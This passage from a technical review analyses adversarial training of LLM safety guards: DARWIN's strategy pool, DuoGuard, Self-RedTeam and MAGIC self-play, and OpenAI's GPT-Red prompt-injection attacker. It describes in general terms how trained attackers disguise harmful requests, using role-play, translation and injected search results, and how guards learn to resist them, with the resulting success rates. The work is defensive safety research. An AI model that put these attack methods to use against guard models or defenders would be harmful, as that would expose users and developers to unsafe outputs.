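An episode with an old opponent trains only the current side, so keeping old opponents doesn't give either side more training data per episode. In that respect, this comparison is cleaner than the one for FORK. The defender gained only 0.42 points from old attackers alone, which is less than the variation of about one point between repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint.

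Most of the improvement appeared only when the attacker had a history too. The attacker from that version succeeded 65.65% of the time against an untrained defender, compared with 58.20% when only the defender met old opponents. The defender may therefore have benefited from a stronger current attacker more than from remembering old ones. That would be a reason to keep old defenders, which developers of guard models rarely do. (A related system, GPT-Red, trains its attacker against several defenders that learn at the same time.)

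These results also come from one training run per version. In a repeated evaluation of the finished models, keeping a history on both sides reduced attack success from 28.1% to 25.8%, but the attacker in that evaluation came from the run with both histories. The defender from that run had trained alongside this attacker, which may have given it an advantage. A fairer test would use an attacker that neither defender had trained against.

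### Using saved attackers to produce new training data

Zhang and colleagues found a second use for their saved attackers, with much larger effects. After the reinforcement learning, they had two stronger models perform tasks while the saved attackers tried to mislead them. They kept only the runs in which the model completed the task and the attack failed, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. For comparison, they trained on demonstrations collected under fixed attack templates, using the same stronger models, amount of data and number of updates. The table gives attack success rates.

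| Defender before imitation | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.00% | 5.98% |
| Trained with the attacker | 9.01% | 0.25% |

The amount of data was equal, so the difference between the columns must come from the attackers. But the columns compare trained attackers with fixed templates. None of the versions used demonstrations collected only under the newest attacker, which might have done just as well.

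The figure of 0.25% also overstates the defender's robustness, because the test attacker came from the same training run as the attackers behind the demonstrations. When four saved attackers each had two attempts at every task, at least one attempt succeeded on 4.97% of tasks. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the earlier reinforcement learning reduced attack success from 37.4% to 15.8%, and imitation then reduced it only to 14.1%. Most of the robustness against an unfamiliar adaptive attacker came from training the attacker and defender together, while saved attackers helped most against attackers similar to them.

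### A pool of strategies that only grows

*DARWIN* trains a separate guard model and keeps its history as a pool of written strategies for disguising a request. The attacker works from this pool and has no trained weights of its own. The pool grows from 50 to 200 strategies during training. New strategies come from public sources, from combining and altering existing ones, and from analysing failed attempts. A candidate joins the pool only if it differs enough from the existing strategies and works often enough against a small test model.

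This arrangement preserves the defender's practice material and also keeps the attacker from losing old tactics, since its strategies stay in a written list. *DARWIN* argues that an attacker that stores its skills in its weights, as the one in *MAGIC* does, can forget old tactics while it learns new ones.

In each round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests and tries to make the current guard mislabel them. It stops as soon as a disguise works. If none works within the allowed number of attempts, the last one becomes the training example. The guard then trains on the disguised and the original versions with equal weight:

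loss = average loss on disguised requests + average loss on original requests

Training continues from the guard's previous weights, which *DARWIN* presents as a way to retain robustness to earlier attacks.

The attacker learns which strategies tend to succeed and favours them, so the guard gets less practice against an old strategy it has learned to stop. As with success weights, the guard may then forget how to stop that strategy without anyone noticing. But the strategy stays in the pool, so the attacker can still try it occasionally and return to it if it starts working.

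*DARWIN* compares this schedule with four alternatives that had the same budget and number of training samples. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each guard blocked, averaged over nine benchmarks. Qwen3Guard, the model that training started from, blocked 84.7%.

| Source of training attacks | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|
| Fixed data set written by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fixed pool of 100 strategies, new attacks during training | 90.3% |
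| Fixed pool of 200 strategies, new attacks during training | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Growing pool with feedback | 95.0% |

The best guard seems to have done better because its attacker concentrated on the current guard's weaknesses. More training data can't explain the result, since the budgets were matched. A larger supply of strategies doesn't fully explain it either. A guard that faced the final attacker's 200 strategies from the start did 2.5 points worse, and growing the pool without feedback did slightly worse than that.

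None of these alternatives removes old strategies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of keeping them. Testing that would require another run with the same budget and a pool limited to, for example, the newest 25 strategies. If the resulting guard did as well as the 95.0% version, keeping the older strategies would have contributed little.

*DARWIN* reports that later guards withstand earlier attackers better than earlier guards do, so there is no sign of large-scale forgetting. Attackers still improve against a guard that stops training. The attacker with 150 strategies got 84% of its attempts past the guard that had trained against only 50. The pool may have prevented forgetting, but the guard might have retained its skills anyway, since it kept its weights between rounds and continued to train on plain harmful requests.

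The guard also improved against families of attacks that were absent from its training. Success rates for these families fell from 54% against the guard from the 50-strategy stage to 26% against the guard from the 200-strategy stage. They ended at 38% when the pool grew without feedback, and at 49% when the pool stayed fixed at 50 strategies. Remembering particular old attackers can't directly explain the improvement, because these attacks were never in the pool. Training against a more varied pool may have taught the guard to judge the underlying request rather than its disguise.

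In the Sangfor results, by contrast, five updates against other threats barely improved detection of requests in mathematical notation. Each of those updates concentrated on one threat, while *DARWIN* draws on up to 200 strategies in one run. Variety within a round may help a guard generalize more than the same number of examples of a single strategy.

### Old attacks need harmless counterparts

A classifier that trains on more disguised attacks can more easily learn to treat disguises themselves as harmful. *DARWIN* tested this by removing the harmless part of its training data in stages. The classifier trained on all the data allowed 80.0% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. That share fell to 59.0% when the harmless training requests were only in plain form, and to 25.0% when there were none. Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts, so a developer who looked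 only at the attack success rate would have preferred them.

Ming and colleagues build the same safeguard into every update of the Sangfor guard. A typical round produces about 4,000 examples, split evenly between harmful and harmless and between Chinese and English. If the new threat is a way of disguising requests, the harmless half consists mostly of ordinary safe requests in the same disguise. If it is a new category of harm, such as helping people gamble, every harmless example makes a legitimate request on the same topic. Replaying an old attack without its harmless counterparts might teach the guard to block safe requests that share the attack's disguise or topic.

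### Accumulated texts and the DuoGuard theorem

DuoGuard keeps its history of past attackers as accumulated texts. Deng and colleagues claim to have rigorously proved that the game between its generator and classifier converges to a Nash equilibrium, but two features of the setting limit what a developer can conclude from this result.

One assumption is that the classifier can assign any probability to any text. If every text has a single correct label, the classifier can give that label a probability of 1 for every text, which is optimal against every generator. Like the same freedom in the theorem of Zheng and colleagues, this assumption rules out the problems that keeping past attackers is supposed to solve.

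The other is the generator's penalty for moving away from its starting model. With the usual form of that penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence with strength β, the generator's best response to a fixed classifier has a known formula. If q₀(x) is the probability that the starting model writes text x, and p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, then the best response writes x with probability

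q(x) = q₀(x) · p(x)^(−1/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β = 1 and the classifier gives some kind of harmful text only a 1% chance of being harmful. The generator then writes such texts at most 100 times as often as before. If they made up one in a million of its original outputs, they still make up no more than one in ten thousand. A human attacker who discovers the weakness can exploit it on every attempt. An equilibrium against a penalized generator therefore doesn't imply robustness against an unrestricted one, even if the classifier has unlimited capacity.

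Deng and colleagues trained three classifiers with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on their generated data, and each classifier's average F1 score was between 71 and 77 in all four languages. Their main model had the highest average score of the guards they compared, including a Llama Guard model with eight billion parameters. The data also worked for base models from two families, Qwen and Llama. This suggests that mistakes collected from one classifier can still be useful after a change of base model, which matters for anyone who stores texts instead of attackers.

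But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of keeping past attackers. The rival guards used different training data and methods, and DuoGuard had two million labelled examples before the generator produced any. A direct test would train one classifier on all the accumulated attacks and another on an equal number from the newest generator alone, then test both against the earlier generators.

### Updating a guard in a live product

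The guard that Ming and colleagues maintain at Sangfor faces new threats from real attackers and customers' traffic, not from a trained opponent. A round starts when the company's security team confirms that the current version misses a new threat. Language models then write new training data from a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. The current guard helps to choose which of these texts to keep. If it mostly misses harmful examples of the new threat, the system shifts the training set towards harmful examples, and if it mostly blocks harmless ones, the system shifts the set towards harmless examples.

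This is a fast way to respond to the newest attacker. Over two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a human taking over the training. Each took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Ming and colleagues report that the guard kept its general ability to screen traffic through all six updates they followed in detail.

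The controlled experiments test how training examples are chosen and whether an extra corrective stage of training helps. They don't compare a guard that trains on earlier threats with one that omits them. The adapted guard did worse when its training examples were shifted away from the guard's own errors instead of towards them, which supports concentrating on difficult cases. Its lead over fixed guards on the six new threats is unsurprising, since it had trained on those threats and the others hadn't.

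One part of the system could miss forgetting altogether. To find kinds of harm that nobody has reported, it looks for traffic that is unlike anything in the training set. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar training examples, and computes

novelty of x = average over those ten examples x′ of (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system flags a conversation if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples, where each example is scored against the rest of the training set. Groups of at least 30 similar flagged conversations go to the security team.

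After each update, the new data join the training set, so a threat that the guard has learned no longer counts as novel and doesn't trigger repeated alarms. But if a later update makes the guard forget that threat, renewed attacks will still resemble the stored examples and get low novelty scores. No alarm is raised even though the old attacker has become effective again, and the company has to rely on customers or its own testers to notice. Rerunning the tests for every earlier threat after each update would close this gap. Ming and colleagues have published nine test sets for their six threats, which could be used for this.

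## What happens when attacker and defender learn at the same time?

Most of the schedules so far freeze one side while the other trains, often until it is close to a best response. In self-play, both sides learn in the same run and neither waits for the other to finish. A typical training step goes like this:

1. The current attacker writes a batch of attacks.
2. The current defender answers them.
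3. A judge scores each exchange.
4. Both sides change their weights slightly, and the next step starts from the new versions.

When attacker and defender learn at the same time, the attacks are never more than one step out of date. Unlike in latest-only training, the defender therefore can't adapt fully to an attacker that no longer exists.

But small steps don't remove cycles by themselves. Take an invented game with two attack styles and two classifiers, where each classifier holds one style to 10% and lets the other through 70% of the time. Let p be the attacker's share of A1 minus one half, and q the defender's share of C1 (which stops A1) minus one half. The average success rate is then 0.4 − 1.2pq, and the equilibrium is p = q = 0. If both sides take a small step at the same moment, then

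new p = p − a·q
new q = q + a·p

where a depends on the size of the step. The squared distance from the equilibrium, p² + q², grows by a factor of 1 + a² every time. With a = 0.1, the two sides circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and each circle is 37% wider than the last. If the defender instead moves second and reacts to the new p, the circles stay the same size. Their average is close to the equilibrium, as in fictitious play, but the newest version keeps going round.

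A penalty that pulls both sides towards a fixed point can stop the circling. Suppose both sides start from equal mixtures, and the penalty moves them 1% of the way back to that start at every step. The circles then shrink by about a quarter each time round. Many systems have such a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that model is far from the equilibrium, though, training settles on a compromise between the two.

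### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that first appeared in 2025 and uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model receives a plain request, harmful half the time and harmless otherwise, with instructions to disguise it. It then answers the disguised version under the defender's instructions. In each role it reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

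A separate guard model, WildGuard, judges whether the disguised request and the answer are harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. These points are reversed for the attacker, so it gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The attacker earns a further reward when the disguised request keeps the original's harmful or harmless intent.

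Both roles then update the same weights. For each token (a word or part of a word) at position t in an output, the algorithm computes

advantage(t) = reward − β · (sum over i ≥ t of log(π(i)/π₀(i)))

where π(i) is the probability that the current model gives to token i, π₀(i) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. The algorithm then subtracts the average advantage for that role and divides by that role's standard deviation. Training makes tokens with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

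Liu and colleagues found that doing this rescaling separately for each role was critical. Suppose rewards are +1 or −1 and the attacker wins 10% of exchanges. Rescaled among attacker outputs only, a success counts +3 and a failure −0.33, so the model learns mostly from its rare successes. If the algorithm pooled both roles, a success would count +1 and a failure −1, and nearly all of the attacker's training would consist of penalties for failed attacks.

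The main comparison is with a defender trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general quality, which the last column measures as a win rate against GPT-4o.

| Training | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Disguised harmless requests answered | Chat win rate |
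|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play let through fewer attacks in most of these comparisons, but it also refused more harmless requests. With conversations included, refusals of disguised harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 3.1%, so part of the gain in safety may come from a more cautious model. Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, because the model has to practise attacking as well as defending. The comparison was with a fixed data set, which is a weak baseline. Nobody compared Self-RedTeam with a schedule that keeps old attackers, so the experiment supports training against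 a changing attacker rather than a static one but doesn't show which kind of changing attacker is best.

The trained model also held up better than the original against attack methods from outside the training run. PAIR, which rewrites a request repeatedly until it works, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 10.8% of the time after training, down from 21.8%. The multi-turn method X-Teaming was much harder to stop and still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

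Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. With self-play, no single tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks. A frozen defender never learns to block the tactic that works, so training doesn't push the attacker to find another.

### Do shared weights hold the attacker back?

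La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that one set of weights can't serve two opposed goals. An update that makes the model a better attacker also changes the defender, and they argue that these conflicting updates eventually leave the model at a compromise where it stops improving.

Their argument starts from the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the average reward fastest. Let a be an attack, d the defender's answer, and r the defender's reward. The shared model writes the exchange with probability π(a) · π(d|a), and J is the average of r over all exchanges. Changing the weights changes both factors, so

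gradient of J = average of r · ∇log π(a) + average of r · ∇log π(d|a)

The first term changes which attacks the model writes, and the second changes how it answers them. The defender wants to raise J and controls the answers, so its update is

g_D = average of r · ∇log π(d|a)

The attacker wants to lower J and controls the attacks, so its update is

g_A = −(average of r · ∇log π(a))

Adding the two gives the expression of La Malfa and colleagues:

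g_D + g_A = average of r · (∇log π(d|a) − ∇log π(a))

They incorrectly describe it as the sum of the two sides' full gradients, which would be zero because the attacker's objective is exactly −J. The expression holds if each role's reward changes only the probability of that role's own text, which is how Self-RedTeam trains.

If the defence succeeds, r is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid attacks it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones. But an attacker with its own weights also drops attacks that fail, as part of ordinary learning, and this leads to stronger attacks whenever the attacker happens to find one that works.

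Sharing does add a side effect, and its size can be worked out. Since the gradient of J equals g_D − g_A, an attacker update of size η changes the defender's average reward by about

η · (g_D·g_A − |g_A|²)

The second part is the harm that any attacker does by improving. The first part, the inner product g_D·g_A, exists only because the weights are shared. It is positive when the two updates point in similar directions, in which case practising attacks also improves the defence, and negative when they conflict. A defender update has the same side effect with the opposite sign in J. When both happen together, the inner products cancel:

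change in J ≈ η · (|g_D|² − |g_A|²)

This is the same change as with separate weights. The cancellation is only partial in Self-RedTeam, which scales the two roles' rewards differently, and it holds only for small steps. It also applies only to the average reward on current attacks, not to how widely the attacker explores. Even so, the gradient expression doesn't establish a collapse. That would require evidence that the two updates conflict strongly during real training, which La Malfa and colleagues didn't measure. The two roles also receive different instructions, which lets one network behave differently in each.

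### Separate adapters on a frozen model

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, may be useful even if the diagnosis is wrong. It freezes the base model and trains two small add-ons called LoRA adapters, one for attacking and one for defending, so updating the attacker can't change the defender's weights. For each of the model's large weight matrices, an adapter adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the adapters add about 250 million parameters, or 2%.

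On fixed safety tests, separate adapters clearly beat Self-RedTeam at three billion parameters, with attack success on WildGuardTest of 12.2% for separate adapters and 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. At seven billion the results were mixed, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven tests of refusing harmful requests. If conflicting updates were the main problem, we might expect them to hurt Self-RedTeam at every size, though a larger network could have more capacity to keep the attacker and defender roles apart.

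La Malfa and colleagues also played the two methods against each other on 100 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by GPT-5.4.

| Attacker | Defender | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

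The attackers with their own adapters were stronger against the same original model, and the margin is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gap between the last two rows also comes from the attackers rather than from a stronger defence. At three billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's defender cut its opponent's success by about half compared with the original model, and the adapter defender cut its opponent's by two thirds. At seven billion, the cuts were a quarter and a third. With only 100 requests, these differences between defenders are too small to trust.

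The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because freezing the base model protects skills that full training can damage. An analysis by GPT-5.4 found that Self-RedTeam's smallest attacker often wrote comments about how to improve an attack instead of writing one. A cleaner test would compare two adapters with a single adapter that serves both roles. One seven-billion-parameter run with larger separate adapters broke down between steps 50 and 100, and the share of harmless requests it answered on one test fell from 90% to 3%.

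### Two models that take short turns

*MAGIC* uses two complete models for the attacker and defender, and it also cites conflicting updates to justify this choice. The models alternate every 15 training steps, starting with the defender. Fifteen steps are far too few for either model to reach a best response, so the schedule is closer to simultaneous learning than to the long alternating rounds of DuoGuard.

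An ordinary language model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. *MAGIC* therefore first trains its attacker on examples of 20 rewriting styles, with written reasoning that leads from the original request to the disguised one. During the game, the attacker combined styles it had learned separately, such as role-play and translation.

The side that is learning writes four outputs for each input, and the training signal compares them with one another:

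advantage = (reward − average of the four rewards) / (standard deviation of the four)

For example, suppose the defender gains 1.5 points for safely refusing a harmful request and loses 1.5 for a harmful answer. If three of its four answers to an attack are safe refusals and one is harmful, each refusal gets an advantage of 0.58 and the harmful answer gets −1.73. If all four are safe refusals, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from that attack.

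A practical reason to train both sides together is that a defender learns nothing more from a frozen attacker once it stops everything that attacker writes, whereas a learning attacker keeps producing attacks that sometimes work. The attacker can stall for the same reason. If all four of its attempts fail equally, it has no signal about which came closest.

*MAGIC* reports much lower attack success rates than Self-RedTeam. On WildGuardTest, the rates for a seven-billion-parameter model were 36.5% before training, 25.5% with Self-RedTeam and 2.3% with *MAGIC*. But the judge on this test was Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the rewards in *MAGIC*, while Self-RedTeam had trained against WildGuard. The gap was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate across five automated attack methods was 55% against the original model, 38% against Self-RedTeam and 30% against *MAGIC*.

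To find out whether the attacker has to keep learning, *MAGIC* trained several reduced versions of the seven-billion model:

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
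| Learning attacker without initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method let through more attacks than any of the reduced versions, but it answered far more harmless requests than the version with a frozen attacker. The version with no attacker refused half of the disguised harmless requests, so it seems to have learned to treat any disguise as a sign of an attack.

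The learning attacker had opposite effects in the two studies. In Self-RedTeam, it led to fewer successful attacks but a few more refusals, while in MAGIC it led to fewer refusals but more successful attacks. Both results could reflect shifts along the same trade-off between caution and helpfulness. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare defenders that refuse the same share of harmless requests.

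*MAGIC* also played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another. It reports that attackers improved early, defenders then caught up, and the game gradually settled. It interprets this as an equilibrium, but the results would look the same if the attacker had stopped receiving a useful training signal. Both papers prove that a defender at equilibrium answers safely, but not that training reaches an equilibrium.

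### One attacker against many defenders

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this attacker, which specializes in prompt injection, like the one in ARLAS. The attacker started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models.

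Each training step goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, one defender from the population, a place where the attacker may insert text (such as a single search result), and a harmful goal.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on that defender, sees how it reacts, and revises them.
3. It submits one final attack, and the system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which earn nothing.
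5. The defender carries on with its task after reading the attack.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal and the defender for completing the task it was given. Both then update.

The population of defenders included OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that a varied population gave the attacker an incentive to look for each defender's weakness. In a related test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight, which fits this explanation. But they give no figures for the single-defender runs and don't compare populations of different sizes, so it's unclear how much variety is enough, or whether training for longer against a single strong defender would have worked as well.

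Smaller experiments tracked how the two sides develop. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a new strategy, then fell as the defender learned to resist that strategy. The defender's robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily and ended higher than when the defender trained against frozen attackers, even ones that could try out attacks first.

Wallace and colleagues then tested saved attackers against saved defenders. Later attackers almost always did better, against old and new defenders alike. In the three-by-three game, by contrast, each new attacker beats the current classifier but does worse than an older attacker against another classifier. The population probably doesn't explain the difference, because these smaller experiments appear to have used a single defender.

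### From the attacker to a released model

OpenAI trained the attacker without GPT-5.6, then used it to write prompt injections that were added to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Earlier versions of the attacker had supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.2. Over several releases, training therefore alternates slowly between the two sides. Each new model trains against the latest attacker, and the next attacker trains against a range of old models, which gives it a history of defenders, as in fictitious play.

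GPT-5.6's reported robustness is high. It trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and was then tested on the stronger half and on whole types of task left out of its training. It resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and up to 89% in the best. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 in the setting of a public prompt-injection competition, with the chance to try out attacks first. None of the human competitors' stored attacks worked. GPT-5.6's robustness to attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

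These are the developer's own results, and several come from tests using the same attacker that wrote the training data. The human attacks are more independent, but people wrote them for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. The comparisons between releases also don't separate the effect of this training from other changes to the models. Wallace and colleagues don't report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without the attacker, which would isolate that effect.

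### Why did one attacker keep improving while another fell back?

In the FORK experiment, an old attacker became more effective again after a guardrail update, whereas the same kind of table for GPT-Red shows nearly steady progress. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since the old attacker's gain in FORK was small and Wallace and colleagues tested only one type of task. The tables also measure slightly different things. Attackers can improve against every defender while the defenders lose their ability to stop particular old attacks, and a rising average robustness score could hide that loss.

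The stage of training may also matter. An attacker's success depends partly on general skill and partly on how well its style matches the defender's weakness. The three-by-three game includes only style, and a change of style can move the success rate against a given classifier by as much as 60 percentage points. A newer attacker is sure to beat an older one against every classifier only if its general skill has improved by more than that. GPT-Red's early attackers were weak and had a lot of room to improve. FORK's attackers gained only a few points a round, so differences in style could determine which attacker did better. If the stage of training does matter, GPT-Red could also begin to cycle once its general progress slows.

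The method of attack offers another explanation. Suppose an attacker in the three-by-three game could try all three styles on the classifier before submitting one. It would succeed 70% of the time against C1, C2 or C3, and no attacker limited to one style could do better against any of them. The defender would gain nothing by switching among those three classifiers. Only the all-round classifier C4 would earn the defender a better reward, so training would push it towards general robustness. Optimal Adversarial Training stopped the cycling of linear classifiers in much the same way, by letting the attack change as the classifier changed.

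GPT-Red is close to such an attacker. It learns to search for a weakness, and during training it sometimes receives the defender's full response and the probabilities behind each word. FORK's attacker also adapts, but with only five tries and less information. FORK's defender may also have less room to improve, because training changes only its written rules. Rerunning the GPT-Red experiment with an attacker that must submit its first attempt would show how much of the steady progress depends on the search.

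## What changes when the two sides' goals are not exact opposites?

In GPT-Red's training, an attack that only confuses the defender earns neither side a reward, because the attacker misses its harmful goal and the defender doesn't finish its task. The game is therefore not zero-sum, so Robinson's proof that fictitious play converges doesn't directly cover it. Some departures from zero-sum don't change how training behaves, but others can stop it from ever converging.

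False positives are the most familiar mismatch, since they harm the developer but not most attackers. Attackers also have expenses of their own, such as computing time, and training systems change the attacker's goal artificially, for example by penalizing drift from the starting model or giving invalid attacks no reward. The two sides may also have different judges, which can disagree about whether an attack worked. Classifiers also train on a smooth loss such as −log p instead of their error rate, because a tiny change in a network's weights usually leaves the error rate unchanged, which gives training no direction to follow.

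### Costs that depend on only one side's choice

The derivation below applies an old idea from game theory to safety classifiers and doesn't come from a published paper. Let M(i, j) again be the success rate of attack style i against classifier j. Suppose the classifier minimizes M(i, j) + f(j), where f(j) is a penalty for its false positives on ordinary traffic. The attacker maximizes M(i, j) − g(i), where g(i) is the cost of using style i. Now compare this with a zero-sum game in which the attacker maximizes, and the classifier minimizes, the single quantity

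Z(i, j) = M(i, j) + f(j) − g(i)

f(j) is the same for every style the attacker compares against a given classifier, so it can't affect which style is best. Likewise, g(i) is the same for every option the classifier compares against a given attacker. Each side therefore has the same best responses as in the zero-sum game. This also holds against mixtures, because the payoff of a mixture is an average.

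Fictitious play uses only best responses, so it produces the same models in Z and in the original game if the starting point and the tie-breaking rule are the same. Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages approach equilibrium in Z, which has the same equilibria as the original game.

Multiplying one side's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change its best responses either. For example, if an attacker loses an account worth c whenever the classifier blocks an attempt, its payoff changes from M to M − c·(1 − M). This equals (1 + c)·M − c, which is the old payoff multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

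To see the effect on the equilibrium, take the three-by-three game and suppose that C1's false positives cost the developer 0.06 and that style A3 costs the attacker 0.06. The equilibrium then changes as follows:

| | Without costs | With both costs |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's shares of C1, C2, C3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 40%, 27% |
| Attacker's shares of A1, A2, A3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 40%, 27%, 33% |

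The drawbacks of each side's options change the other side's mixture. The defender still uses C1 a third of the time despite its false positives, because any other share would let attackers do better with one style than with the others. Attackers use A1 more often, which makes C1 worth its false positives. The defender also uses C3 less, because A3's drawback for attackers already discourages the attacks that C3 stops.

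That last change is dangerous if the cost exists only in training. An attacker who can use A3 without that cost succeeds 44% of the time against the new mixture, up from 40% against the old one. Fictitious play still converges when only one side has costs, but it can converge to a different point.

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) uses payoff structure to define a class that includes games like this one. It proves that the class contains exactly the games in which a broad range of schemes for coordinating the players' choices can't improve on any equilibrium that uses every strategy. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) gives an example from economics that closely resembles the derivation above. In this contest, players compete for a prize and each pays for its own effort, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one.

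A developer can check for this property if the cross-play table records both sides' scores. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, present an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the table. The idea behind such a check is simple. For any two attackers i and i′ and any two classifiers j and j′, calculate

T(i, j) − T(i′, j) − T(i, j′) + T(i′, j′)

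once with T as the attacker's payoff and once with T as the classifier's loss. Terms that depend on only one side's choice cancel. If the second result is always the same positive multiple of the first, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Measured success rates are noisy, so real tables could only pass approximately.

### Which mismatches matter?

| Source of mismatch | Depends on | Same best responses as a zero-sum game? |
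|---|---|---|
| False positives on ordinary traffic | Classifier only | Yes |
| Attacker's computing costs | Attacker only | Yes |
| Fixed fine for an invalid attack | Attacker only | Yes |
| Attacker's penalty for drifting from its starting model | Attacker only | Yes |
| Judges that differ only in scale | Both, in proportion | Yes |
| Judges that disagree about particular exchanges | Both | Not in general |
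| Invalid attacks that earn nothing but stay in the classifier's training data | Both | Not in general |
| Attackers who value kinds of harm differently from the developer | Both | Not in general |
| A smooth loss for one side and the error rate for the other | Both | Not in general |

False positives belong in the first row only if the harmless requests come from a fixed source. In DuoGuard and Self-RedTeam, the attacker also writes the harmless requests, so the false-positive rate depends on both sides. Both systems keep the two sides opposed by rewarding the attacker for false positives as well.

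If an attack is invalid because it no longer asks for anything harmful, a penalty for it depends only on what the attacker wrote. But cancelling the attacker's reward while still training the classifier to block the text creates a real mismatch, because the classifier is trained to block something the attacker gets no reward for writing. Removing the text from both sides' training avoids this.

A mixture of two attackers drifts less from the starting model than the two do on average, so the drift penalty isn't a simple average over strategies. The best responses still match those of a zero-sum game, but Robinson's theorem assumes simple averages, so it no longer proves convergence by itself.

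The two sides can be scored by different judges and still have opposed goals, as long as any change of strategies that helps one side hurts the other. Game theorists call such a game strictly competitive. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved that every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game with rescaled and shifted payoffs, which others had often claimed without proof.

Even judges that do disagree may do little harm at the equilibrium itself. Suppose that the attacker's judge measures the success rate S, and that the classifier's judge never differs from it by more than δ for any pairing. At an equilibrium (x*, y*) of the mismatched game, the classifier can't improve by its own judge's measure. By the attacker's measure, it can't improve by more than 2δ:

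S(x*, y*) ≤ S(x*, y) + 2δ for every y

Since x* is already the attacker's best response to y*, the classifier's exploitability is at most 2δ. If the judges disagree on 2% of exchanges, their disagreement therefore adds at most four percentage points to exploitability. The bound doesn't guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium, and in some games training never does.

### Shapley's game

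Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample is only slightly more complicated than rock-paper-scissors. The table uses the payoffs from *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022). Attackers are in the rows, defenders are in the columns, and each cell lists the attacker's payoff first.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| A2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
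| A3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chen and colleagues split this game into two, apart from a constant. One is rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner gains 0.5 and the loser loses 0.5. In the other, the two sides have identical interests: both lose 1 in the diagonal cells and gain 0.5 elsewhere. The players therefore compete, but both want to avoid three of the nine outcomes. In safety training, those outcomes might be exchanges that end in useless text, which neither side's judge rewards.

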